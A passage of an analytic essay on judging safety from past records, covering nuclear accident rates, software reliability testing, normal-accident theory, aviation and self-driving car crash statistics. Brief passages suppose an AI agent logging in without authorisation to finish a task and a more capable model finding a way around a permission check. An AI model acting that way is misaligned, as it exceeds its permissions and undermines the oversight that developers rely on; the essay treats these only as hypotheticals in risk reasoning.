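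BP made this mistake with fatal results. In 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel later found that BP had treated falling personal injury rates at its American refineries as a sign that its processes were safe. Slips and falls have different causes from explosions, so preventing them did little to prevent an explosion.

Small failures can still be informative if they share a cause with large ones, as the damaged fuel tanks on Concorde did. An agent that logs in without authorisation to finish a task may do more damage if someone gives it the same kind of task and wider access. Its factual errors are a much poorer guide to that risk, even if thousands are on record.

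### The anthropic shadow

Historical records cannot include human extinction, because nobody would be left to write them. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that this gap makes us underestimate the risk of catastrophes that could have prevented our existence.

Imagine 1,000 planets with life. Each has a 50% chance of suffering a catastrophe, and after a catastrophe there is a 10% chance that intelligent observers still appear. On average, 500 planets avoid the catastrophe and 50 of the others recover, so 550 end up with observers. Only 50 of these 550, or 9%, have a catastrophe in their past. Observers who took 9% as the risk would be too low by a factor of 5.5. If *P* is the chance of a catastrophe and *Q* the chance that observers appear after one, the general formula is:

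*share of observers with a catastrophe in their past* = *PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*)

This share approaches zero as *Q* does, unless a catastrophe was certain. The "shadow" is the part of history that observers cannot find in their own past. It mostly covers severe and recent events, because life has had less time to recover from them.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this conclusion. He denies that our survival biases the historical record the way a list of surviving companies biases an estimate of business failures. The arithmetic about the 550 planets is correct, but it describes an average across many planets, and we have to decide what one planet's record supports. The chance that a planet avoids the catastrophe and has observers is 1 − *P*, which doesn't depend on *Q*. On this reasoning, a clean record is ordinary evidence that *P* is low.

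Suppose the risk of extinction in each of 20 past periods was either 1% or 20%, and we start by thinking both equally likely. A species has an 82% chance of surviving all 20 periods at the lower risk and a 1.2% chance at the higher, so our survival reduces the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 1.4%. Someone who believes in the anthropic shadow may object that our record should leave the probability at 50%, because survivors would see a clean record in either case. But if we take our existence as given, we also have to do so when choosing the starting probabilities. Those should then already favor the lower risk, because species facing the higher risk rarely last this long.

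The main question is whether someone's own existence can count as evidence. People who treat themselves as a random choice from whichever observers exist may say no, at least in a universe so large that some observers would survive whether the risk was high or low. An example from the philosopher John Leslie supports answering yes. A prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, and they all miss. He would not have been alive to observe any other outcome, but he would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. Thomas's position seems stronger because it treats survival like any other evidence.

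Even if Thomas is right, a clean record is weak evidence about new dangers. *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 300,000 years, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 100,000 per year on the risk of extinction from long-standing natural causes. Surviving a new technology for ten years would give a much weaker bound of about 26% per year, so any much lower estimate has to rest on other evidence.

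## Deciding whether a redesign cancels the old record

When a system has a bad record, its builders often say that they have replaced it and that the old failures no longer count. Nuclear power is a good test of this claim because reactor designs have changed a great deal since the 1950s and we have accident records for the whole period.

### Core melts in old and new reactors

A core melt happens when a reactor's fuel overheats and melts. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, count ten in about 14,500 reactor-years, treating the three reactors that melted at Fukushima in 2011 as one accident. Benjamin and colleagues' total of three was lower, apparently because they left out lesser-known partial melts. The rate depends heavily on the reference class:

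| Reference class | Accidents | Reactor-years per accident |
|---|---|---|
| All core melts on Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's list | 10 | 1,450 |
| Core melts in reactors connected to a power grid | 9 | 1,600 |
| Core melts in pressurised-water and boiling-water reactors | 3 | about 3,600 |
| Accidents at the top level of the international severity scale | 2 | 7,250 |
| Core melts from 1990 to 2011 | 1 | about 9,000 |

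The grid-connected class excludes research reactors, such as one that melted in Idaho in 1961. *How Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents*, a set of slides by Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, lists core melts by reactor design, and the class of water reactors, the most common types today, uses that list. The rate for water reactors assumes that they supplied three-quarters of all reactor-years, and the rate since 1990 assumes that just over 400 reactors ran each year.

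Counting reactors instead of accidents also changes the result. After Fukushima, two French writers divided four exploded reactors by 14,000 reactor-years, multiplied by Europe's 143 reactors and by 30 years, and got 1.22. This is the expected number of explosions, which corresponds to a 71% chance of at least one if they happen independently, but the writers concluded that an accident in Europe was certain. Since three of the four reactors exploded in the same accident, it makes more sense to count two accidents, which lowers the chance to 46%.

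The rate of core melts has almost certainly fallen. If it had stayed at one per 1,450 reactor-years, the chance of no melts from 1990 to 2010 would have been well below 1%. Starting the count just after a melt in 1989 exaggerates the improvement but doesn't account for all of it. The figures don't show how much of the improvement came from new designs, since operators also gained experience and regulators became stricter.

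Escobar Rangel and Lévêque then asked how much Fukushima should change the forecast. In a model that treats every reactor-year since 1955 alike, Fukushima raised the estimated rate of melts by only 8%, because the record already contained nine. In a model where the rate falls steadily, by about 11% a year, it more than tripled the estimate. In the model they preferred, which gives recent years more weight, it raised the estimated risk for the following year tenfold.

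The more credit a forecaster gives for past improvement, the more a new accident should change the forecast. A builder who dismisses the accidents of the 1960s because reactors have improved can't then dismiss Fukushima as one accident in a record going back to the 1950s. Even so, the trend model's estimate after Fukushima was one core melt per 31,000 reactor-years, about a twentieth of the constant-rate estimate, so a forecaster can take a recent accident seriously and still think the redesigns helped.

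### Fewer accidents, but worse ones

In *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2015), Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette conclude that nuclear accidents have become less frequent but more severe. They estimate that with 388 reactors running, there is a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years, which works out to one per 34,000 to 84,000 reactor-years. According to ISHN's *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say*, the researchers think an accident on the scale of Three Mile Island, which cost about $10 billion, is more likely than not every 10 to 20 years.

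A few extreme nuclear accidents can cost more than many moderate ones. Fukushima had cost $166 billion by the time Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* was written. The paper estimates an average loss of about $1.5 billion a year if Fukushima was the worst accident possible, and about $5.5 billion if the worst possible accident would cost ten times as much. Most of the larger figure comes from accidents that have never happened. A redesign that prevents moderate accidents can therefore greatly reduce the number of accidents while barely reducing the expected loss.

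### The industry's reply

Supporters of nuclear power answer that the conditions at Fukushima were exceptional and that new reactors can withstand them. WISE International's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, which is critical of the industry, quotes two builders' estimates of how often core damage would occur. Areva estimated once in 1.6 million reactor-years for its EPR reactor, and Westinghouse estimated about once in two million for its AP1000. The historical rate is about 1,100 times Areva's estimate.

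Experience can't confirm such a figure in any useful time. By the rule of three, confirming it would take 4.8 million reactor-years without a meltdown, or 12,000 years with 400 reactors. The builders get their estimates by listing the ways a reactor could fail and calculating the probability of each. For 400 reactors, *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents* (Bizet and Lévêque, 2016) gives one major accident every 25 years based on past events and one every 2,500 years based on design assessments.

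We can compare earlier design assessments with the historical record. The early American study predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, and later ones predicted about one per 11,000 in 1990 and one per 50,000 in 2008. The historical rate is 8 to 34 times higher than these studies predicted. If Areva's estimate is too optimistic by a similar factor, the EPR would suffer a melt about once in 50,000 to 200,000 reactor-years. This correction is probably too large, because the historical record includes early gas-cooled reactors that the American studies didn't cover, but it could be too small if the new designs have faults nobody has thought of. Even with the full correction, the EPR would be at least 30 times safer than the historical average, so it's reasonable to believe that the new designs are much safer without believing the builders' figures.

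### Testing again after a fix

When engineers repair a single fault, we can calculate how much more testing the earlier failure should require. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied this for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Each time the reactor needs to shut down is called a demand, and the probability of failure on demand is the chance that the software fails on the next demand.

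If the software fails during testing, engineers must find and remove the fault. The regulator could then treat the repaired software as new and repeat the same test. This is less strict than it sounds, because it disregards the failure as well as the successes before it.

Suppose the target is an average failure probability of 1 in 1,000. By Laplace's formula, (*f* + 1)/(*n* + 2), a test without failures then needs 998 demands. Now suppose the software fails on demand 100 and engineers repair it:

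- If the test starts again from zero, the repaired software needs 998 clean demands.
- If the failure still counts, the total must satisfy 2/(*n* + 2) = 1/1,000, so *n* is 1,998. The repaired software needs 1,898 more clean demands.

Restarting the test after each repair also gives a bad system more chances to pass by luck. Software that fails once in 500 demands, twice the target rate, has a 14% chance of completing 998 demands without a failure. If the repairs leave its failure probability unchanged, it has a 52% chance of passing within five attempts.

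The real requirement was stricter. It called for 99% confidence that the failure probability was below 1 in 1,000, which takes 4,602 demands without a failure. After a failure on demand 1,000, Littlewood and Wright's calculation requires another 5,635. But after a failure on demand 4,602, it requires only 2,033, so the repaired software would face an easier test than the original. They preferred to set a target for future performance, such as a 90% chance of no failure in the next 500 demands. The first test is still about 4,600 demands long, but a failure makes the next test longer, however late it occurs.

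Littlewood and Wright assume that the repair leaves the failure probability unchanged. This can be too pessimistic, because the engineers may have removed the cause of nearly every failure. But the fault they removed may have contributed very little to the failure probability, and nobody can tell which from a single failure. A bigger problem is that a repair can introduce a new and worse fault. Littlewood and Wright admit their rule doesn't allow for this, so even the longer test may be too short.

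### How much depends on the starting assumption

Littlewood and Wright, like Laplace, began by treating all failure probabilities as equally likely. That assumption builds in a lot of information, though it may sound neutral. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor instead starts from the few beliefs they can defend and works out the worst case those beliefs allow.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the software fails at most once in 10,000 demands, and the software then completes 1,000 demands without failing. In the worst case, the assessor's initial beliefs put 90% on a failure probability of exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% on some higher value. If that value were very high, the software would almost certainly have failed the test, and if it were only slightly above 1 in 10,000, it would barely raise the average. The value that raises the average most is about 1 in 880.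 The average failure probability after the test is then about 1 in 7,200, the highest that any beliefs consistent with the assessor's statement can give.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, recalculated the 1997 results in this way. Their assessor says only how likely the failure probability is to fall within each of three ranges. These are the same likelihoods that Littlewood and Wright's starting assumption implies. In one of their examples, the aim is a 90% chance of no failure in the next 500 demands:

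| Failures so far | Total demands, Littlewood and Wright | Total demands, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 49,322 |
| 1 | 9,450 | 54,417 |
| 2 | 14,298 | 78,771 |

The failure-free test becomes more than ten times as long, even though the two assessors give every range the same probability. The shorter test depends on how the first assessor spread belief within the ranges, and no evidence supported that choice. Few developers could run the longer test, so the worst case is mainly useful for checking how much a favourable result depends on its assumptions.

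### When the successor is probably no worse

Builders who replace a whole system often argue that the new one must be at least as good as the old. Regulators accept versions of this argument. American rules allow simplified approval for some medical devices if they are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe overall as it was before.

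Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out what the argument supports. Let *p* be the old system's probability of failure on demand, and let *c* be the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse. With probability *c*, the new system fails at most as often as the old one, so in the worst case its failure probability is *p*. With probability 1 − *c* it is worse, and nothing the assessor has said rules out a system that fails every time. The expected failure probability can therefore be as high as:

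*cp* + (1 − *c*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)*c*

| Confidence that the new system is no worse | Worst case if the old system fails 1% of the time | Worst case if the old system fails 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| 99% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 100% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

If a builder is 90% confident that the new system is no worse than the old one, it hardly matters whether the old one failed once in 100 demands or once in 1,000, because nearly all of the risk comes from the 10% chance that the new system is worse. An excellent old record is therefore of little use to a builder who can't justify high confidence in the change.

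Testing can easily rule out a system that fails every time. Littlewood and colleagues consider an assessor who is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the new system's worst-case failure probability is 11%. It falls to 0.5% after 10 demands without a failure, and to just over 0.1% after 1,000. More testing can't bring it below 0.1%, because a new system that is no worse than the old one may be just as bad. For a lower figure, the assessor would need evidence that the old system probably failed much less often than once in 1,000 demands.

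We can't avoid these difficulties by taking everything we believe about the old system as the starting point for the new one. Littlewood and colleagues show that this is too optimistic once testing begins, even if the new system is certainly no worse. In one of their examples, the old system's expected failure probability is about 1 in 1,000, and the new system completes 100,000 demands without failing. Reusing the old beliefs gives the new system an expected failure probability of about 9 in a million, while the worst case is 26 in a million.

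Improvement can make a bad system harder to catch. If the old system was terrible, a successor that is no worse may be mediocre, and a mediocre system passes tests that a terrible one would fail. Someone who applies their beliefs about the old system to the new one expects a terrible system to fail the tests quickly, so they become confident too soon when the new one passes.

### How a good old record can count against the successor

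We would expect a long clean record for the old system to be good news for its successor. But if all we know is that the new system is 90% likely to be no worse, it can be bad news. Suppose the new system must fail at most once in 1,000 demands, and there are two possibilities:

| | Old system fails | New system fails | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old system was poor | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 90% |
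| The old system was excellent | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 10% |

In this example, the new system meets its target only if the old one was poor, which is also the only case in which the new system is no worse than the old one. We start with 90% confidence that the old system was poor, and therefore that the new one meets its target. Then we learn that the old system completed 100 demands without failing. A poor system had only a 37% chance of doing that, so our confidence in the new system drops to 77%. If the old system completed 500 demands without failing, our confidence drops to 6%. The clean record makes it more likely that the old system was excellent, and in this example an excellent old system has a bad successor.

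The example is artificial, and an assessor may find that combination implausible, but the claim "90% likely to be no worse" doesn't exclude it. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) reports the same effect with a target of one failure in 100 million runs. In its example, the assessor is 95% confident that the new system is no worse than the old one, and 90% confident that each system meets a goal stricter than the target. In the worst case, confidence in the new system is highest when the old one has completed about 460 million clean runs, and falls after more.

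*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) removes the effect with a stronger condition, called unconditional improvement. The probability *c* that the new system is no worse than the old one must be the same whatever the old system's true failure rate. In the example above, there would have to be a 90% chance that the new system was no worse even if the old one failed only once in a million demands. Evidence that the old system was excellent would then increase confidence in the new one.

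Under this condition, a very long clean record for the old system gives at least the following confidence that the new system meets its target:

*confidence* = *c*(1 − *e*)^*n* / [*c*(1 − *e*)^*n* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *t*)^*n*]

Here *t* is the target, *n* is the number of clean demands on the new system, and *e* is a failure probability, stricter than *t*, that the assessor has some confidence both systems meet. With no tests of the new system, the confidence is *c*. If *c* is 90%, *t* is 1 in 1,000 and *e* is 1 in 10,000, then 1,000 clean demands raise the confidence to about 96%.

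The old record can therefore save a lot of testing, but even a perfect one can't guarantee more than *c* until somebody tests the new system. The best evidence for *c* is how often similar changes have made things worse. Littlewood and colleagues knew of nobody who had used such an argument and put a number on *c*.

### Which redesigns qualify

An added independent safeguard is the clearest case of unconditional improvement. Suppose engineers leave a reactor's shutdown system unchanged and add a separate monitor that can also shut the reactor down. The reactor now stays on in an emergency only if both fail. The old system alone would have failed in all of those cases too, so the probability of failure can't be higher than before, whatever that probability was.

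This reasoning holds only if the monitor doesn't interfere with the original system and its action is safe. Shutting down a reactor is usually safe, but a monitor that brakes a car hard in fast traffic can cause a crash that the old car would have avoided. Designers also make mistakes when they add safeguards, so *c* should be high but below 100%.

Salako and colleagues compare several kinds of change, and their reasoning extends to a retrained AI model:

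| Change | Probably no worse, whatever the old failure rate? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an independent safeguard | Yes | The safeguard may interfere or act wrongly |
| Repairing a known fault | Yes, if such repairs rarely do harm | The repair may introduce a worse fault |
| Building a replacement with better methods | No | The old system may have been unusually good for its kind |
| Moving a product to a setting that seems easier | No | The new setting may be harder in some unexpected way |
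| Retraining a model | Not without further evidence | The new model may fail where the old one succeeded |

Evidence that new methods are better in general doesn't show that a particular replacement is better than the system it replaces. Better methods usually produce better systems, but an old system that has run for years without failing was probably one of the best that the old methods produced, and its replacement may be only average for the new ones. Moving a product to a new setting carries a similar risk. Engineers reused a guidance unit from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5, believing that conditions there would be no harder. They were wrong, and the first Ariane 5 veered off course and exploded in 1996.

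Retraining a model is more like replacing it than repairing it, because retraining can change its behaviour on any task, including ones the old model handled well. Suppose an old model fails on 20 of 1,000 test tasks and its successor fails on only 10, but the old model had succeeded on 6 of those 10. If each of those 6 tasks is ten times as common in real use as each of the others, the old model fails about 1.9% of the time and the new one about 6.1%. The new model's lower failure rate on the test didn't make it safer for those users. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues also point out that when developers change a self-driving car to improve its performance, there is no reason to assume that its safety improves too.

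A developer who adds a separate permission check to an unchanged AI agent can reasonably still rely on the agent's old record if the check can only block harmful actions and blocking them is safe. If the developer also installs a more capable model in the same release, relying on the old record is no longer reasonable, because the new model may attempt things the old one never tried or find a way around the check.

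## Judging whether failures were avoidable

A builder with a poor record, or no record, may cite another company's success as a precedent. That success may provide a design to copy, but one success doesn't show how often builders succeed.

A single success proves that success is possible, whether it came in three attempts or thirty, but the next builder's chance of success depends on the number of attempts. By Laplace's formula, that chance is 40% after one success in three attempts and about 6% after one in thirty. People who cite a success seldom count the attempts, and abandoned projects are easy to miss.

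### From each failure to all of them

Even if each failure was avoidable on its own, the builder may not have been able to avoid them all. Suppose a system has 50 hazards and each costs £1 million to control. A builder with £30 million could prevent any single failure, but would have to leave 20 hazards uncontrolled. If one of those 20 caused an accident, investigators could truthfully say that the builder could have afforded the missing precaution.

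Precautions also fail sometimes. If a builder controls each of 50 independent hazards 99% of the time, the chance that every control works is 0.99^50, or 60.5%, so the chance of at least one failure is 39.5%. Reducing that chance to 1% would require each control to work about 99.98% of the time, which means failing about a fiftieth as often.

If one weakness, such as a rushed schedule, tends to make many controls fail together, the chance of at least one failure may be lower. In the extreme case, where all 50 controls work or fail together, that chance is only 1%, but any failure means that all 50 fail. None of these figures includes hazards that nobody listed.

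### Hindsight

Failures can also seem more foreseeable afterwards than they did before. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments. Students read a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of each of four outcomes. Some read only the passage. Others also read a sentence naming the outcome that had supposedly occurred, and for most of them that sentence was false.

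Students who read only the passage gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who also read that the British had won gave it 57%. In all 24 such cases that Fischhoff tested, people who were told an outcome rated it more likely than people who weren't, by 10.8 percentage points on average, which roughly doubled its perceived odds.

Some of that increase could be reasonable, since a victory is evidence about how strong the two sides were. But Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, and their estimates were still 9.2 points higher. When he asked students to guess the answers of people who hadn't been told the outcome, the gap was 8.7 points. By this measure, an investigator who thinks a disaster had a 40% chance might have said about 25% beforehand.

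That correction is only a rough guide. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants in 2021, and two failed ones, in 2024 and 2025. Many studies with other materials have found hindsight bias, so it is probably real, but its size in any particular investigation is uncertain.

The best protection against hindsight bias is evidence from before the accident. The night before Challenger's launch, some engineers wanted to delay it, so the claim that managers had a warning doesn't depend on hindsight. California calls OpenAI's July incident "entirely foreseeable", and warnings written before July would support that better than an expert's opinion now. Reviewers could also read the plans of several projects without knowing which had failed. If they can't pick out the failures better than chance, those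 failures were not foreseeable from the plans alone.

### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of unavoidable accidents after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979. He thought two properties made a system prone to them. The first is complex interactions, which means that parts can affect one another in ways the designers didn't plan and the operators can't see. The second is tight coupling, which means that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. In a system with both, small faults will eventually combine into an accident that nobody anticipated. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* explains that Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, not because they are frequent.

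The theory is plausible because a designer who has checked each of 50 parts still can't test all 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Each fault may have been avoidable even if nobody could have foreseen the combination. Perrow also argues in *Normal Accidents* that extra safeguards can create new kinds of accident because they add complexity. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

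Other researchers replied by studying "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work with few accidents. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan's summary of their view, that such organisations can "compensate for well-known human frailties". They do this with backups, constant training, and leaders who put safety first.

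Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that these findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Selection is also a problem, because researchers who choose organisations with good records and list what they have in common can't tell whether organisations with bad records had the same habits. The argument from successes has the same weakness.

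Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. No weapon had exploded by accident, which seems to favour the high-reliability view, but he found many near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear on the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off an alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

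A safeguard could be dangerous too. The Air Force kept a bomber flying near its early-warning radar in Greenland so that, if contact with the base was lost, the crew could check whether it had been attacked. In 1968 a bomber on this mission crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If it had hit the radar, commanders might have mistaken the accident for an attack.

Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this history better. His evidence that much depended on luck is persuasive, but it can't settle the dispute. Perrow's theory predicts that an accident will happen eventually but gives no accident rate, so it is compatible with both fifty years without an accident and a disaster tomorrow.

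### How flying became safer

PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019) summarises a stronger version of Perrow's claim, that in some systems a major accident becomes more likely over time whatever people do to prevent it. Airliners are good evidence against applying this too widely, since Perrow classed aircraft as complex and tightly coupled. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, has calculated how many passengers boarded a flight for each one killed in an accident or attack:

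| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of about 39, even though aircraft came to contain far more software. Better engines and navigation account for part of the improvement, but the industry was also unusually good at learning from failure, for three reasons.

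Crews survive most errors in flying because a second pilot, a warning or some spare height usually prevents a crash, so they can report what went wrong. The industry also survives the crashes that do happen and can apply the lessons to its remaining aircraft.

Independent investigators examine airline accidents. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does this work. It neither regulates airlines nor sells aircraft, so it has less reason than a regulator or manufacturer to defend earlier decisions.

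Finally, airlines and regulators share the findings. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew descended too early. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake weeks before, but United had warned only its own pilots. Two years later, the government opened a confidential reporting system for the whole industry. NASA runs it so that pilots don't have to report their mistakes to their regulator.

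Even this system can work too slowly to prevent a second accident. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed less than five months apart, killing 346 people, after the same flight-control software pushed their noses down. Investigators were still studying the first crash when the second happened.

### Uber and Cruise

Self-driving cars allow a closer test of the argument from successes, because several companies tried to build much the same thing. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) says that two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down programmes at Uber and Cruise.

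In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept reclassifying her and made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber could have avoided the crash with precautions that were cheap and already familiar.

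Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, is a harder case. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise could have programmed the car to check for someone underneath, so the dragging was avoidable. But the car pulled over as a safeguard, which made a rare accident worse, as Perrow would have expected. Moving out of traffic is sensible after most collisions, and few people would have objected beforehand to programming the car to do it.

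The crashes alone did not end either programme. Uber kept its self-driving unit until the end of 2020. Cruise left the dragging out of its first accounts to regulators, and California suspended the company's permits. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, is the success a newcomer would cite. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million driverless miles by Waymo's own researchers. It uses police records to compare the cars with human drivers of similar vehicles on the same types of road in the same places. Teoh and colleagues work for or with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, and their study is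 a preprint that has not yet passed peer review. Waymo also publishes newer figures on its website, using the same methods as its peer-reviewed papers.

| Source | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million, to January 2025 | Injury, at intersections | 96% | 87–99% |
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million, to January 2025 | Airbag deployment, at intersections | 91% | 76–98% |
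| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | Serious enough to report to police | 68% | About 60–76% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Any injury | 82% | About 79–85% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | 95% | About 85–99% |

The last three intervals are approximate. They are based on the number of Waymo crashes and treat the human rate as exact. They account only for chance, so the true figure could lie outside them if the comparison is biased.

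People don't report all their crashes, which may bias the comparison. Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, are never reported to police. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction would be about 74%.

Empty cars are another, since they have no occupants to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless crashes in federal records involved an empty car. Among the more serious crashes, somebody was hurt in 44% of those with an occupied driverless car and 14% of those with an empty one. If all the cars had been occupied, the injury rate might have been about 1.6 times as high. Removing the reporting adjustment as well as making this rough correction is harsher than the evidence warrants, but it would still leave a reduction of about 59%. Waymo also points out that airbags deploy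 whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with an airbag deployment fell by 82% too.

Many people drive old cars, but this explains little of why human drivers do worse than Waymo's cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92% fewer injury claims than for all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than for the newest ones.

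The IIHS study is a useful check on Waymo's own analysis, but it isn't fully independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage and the companies that run the cars supplied the crash reports. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. The rate of all reportable crashes was 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin result means little, because Waymo drove only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag, and at the average human rate we would expect about two such crashes over that distance.

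Together, these studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars are in fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets where they operate. The evidence covers limited parts of a few American cities with little snow, and it excludes freeways. Waymo says it still has too few miles to compare fatal crashes, although it has driven nearly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a test would need if no one died.

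### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's cars have also repeated a failure that the company had tried to fix: driving past stopped school buses whose red lights were flashing. According to dpa-AFX's *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026), Waymo finished updating all 2,895 affected cars in November 2025, but regulators found that most of the reported incidents happened after the update. They are now investigating whether the update worked.

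Something similar happened on freeways. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled 3,871 cars after at least 13 incidents in which they drove onto closed sections of freeway, and kept its cars off freeways while it worked on a fix. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November 2026, after the cars had returned to freeways. California banned Waymo from its freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", and the company withdrew from freeways nationwide. It then recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars twice, once over closed lanes and once because the cars did not reliably stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo had no fix for the hand-signal problem when the recall was announced.

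Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents. The incidents don't contradict the crash comparisons, which leave out freeways, but they show that a company with an excellent record in one setting can fail repeatedly in another. Crash statistics also leave out cars that pass a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, even though the next car to do this might hit a child.

Federal agencies are also investigating a January 2026 crash in Santa Monica, in which a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle. The child had minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. The comparison with a human driver may be right, but it is Waymo's own estimate.

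### Could an outsider have picked Waymo?

Anyone comparing Uber, Cruise and Waymo already knows which company succeeded, which makes the outcome easy to explain. Uber disabled a safeguard and relied on one distracted driver, Cruise was slow to tell regulators the truth, and Waymo published its mileage. But the same facts could have supported a different story. Waymo's driverless mileage in Phoenix grew from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024, according to Teoh and colleagues. If a Waymo car had dragged a pedestrian, critics would probably have cited that growth as proof of haste.

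An outsider who relied on the best-known public statistic would have wrongly judged Cruise safer than Waymo. California publishes how far each company's test cars travel between occasions when a driver has to take over, and in 2021 and 2022 Cruise's cars went about five times as far between takeovers as Waymo's. The figures were a poor measure of safety because the companies tested on different roads and had some discretion over which takeovers to report.

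Crash reports contained a better clue. Teoh and colleagues judged that 35% of Cruise's reported crashes were possibly serious enough for a police report, compared with 18–19% for other companies. This difference is ambiguous, because a company that avoids minor bumps will also have a higher share of serious crashes. To compare crash rates, outsiders need to know how far the cars drove without a driver, and Teoh and colleagues say that other companies publish little or no data on this.

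An outsider in 2022 therefore had some reason to prefer Waymo, which had tested for longer and published more, but not enough to be confident. Publishing the mileage was a mildly good sign, since a company with bad figures has a reason to hide them. A new company that cites Waymo as a precedent should at least publish its driverless mileage and every crash from the start, and say in advance what crash rate would make it stop.

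## Estimating a disaster that has never happened

We can measure Waymo's crash rate because its cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles and have sometimes crashed. Human extinction caused by AI has never happened, and neither has a permanent loss of control, in which people could no longer correct or shut down the systems that run their world. Anyone who estimates the chance of either therefore has to use numbers from something else.

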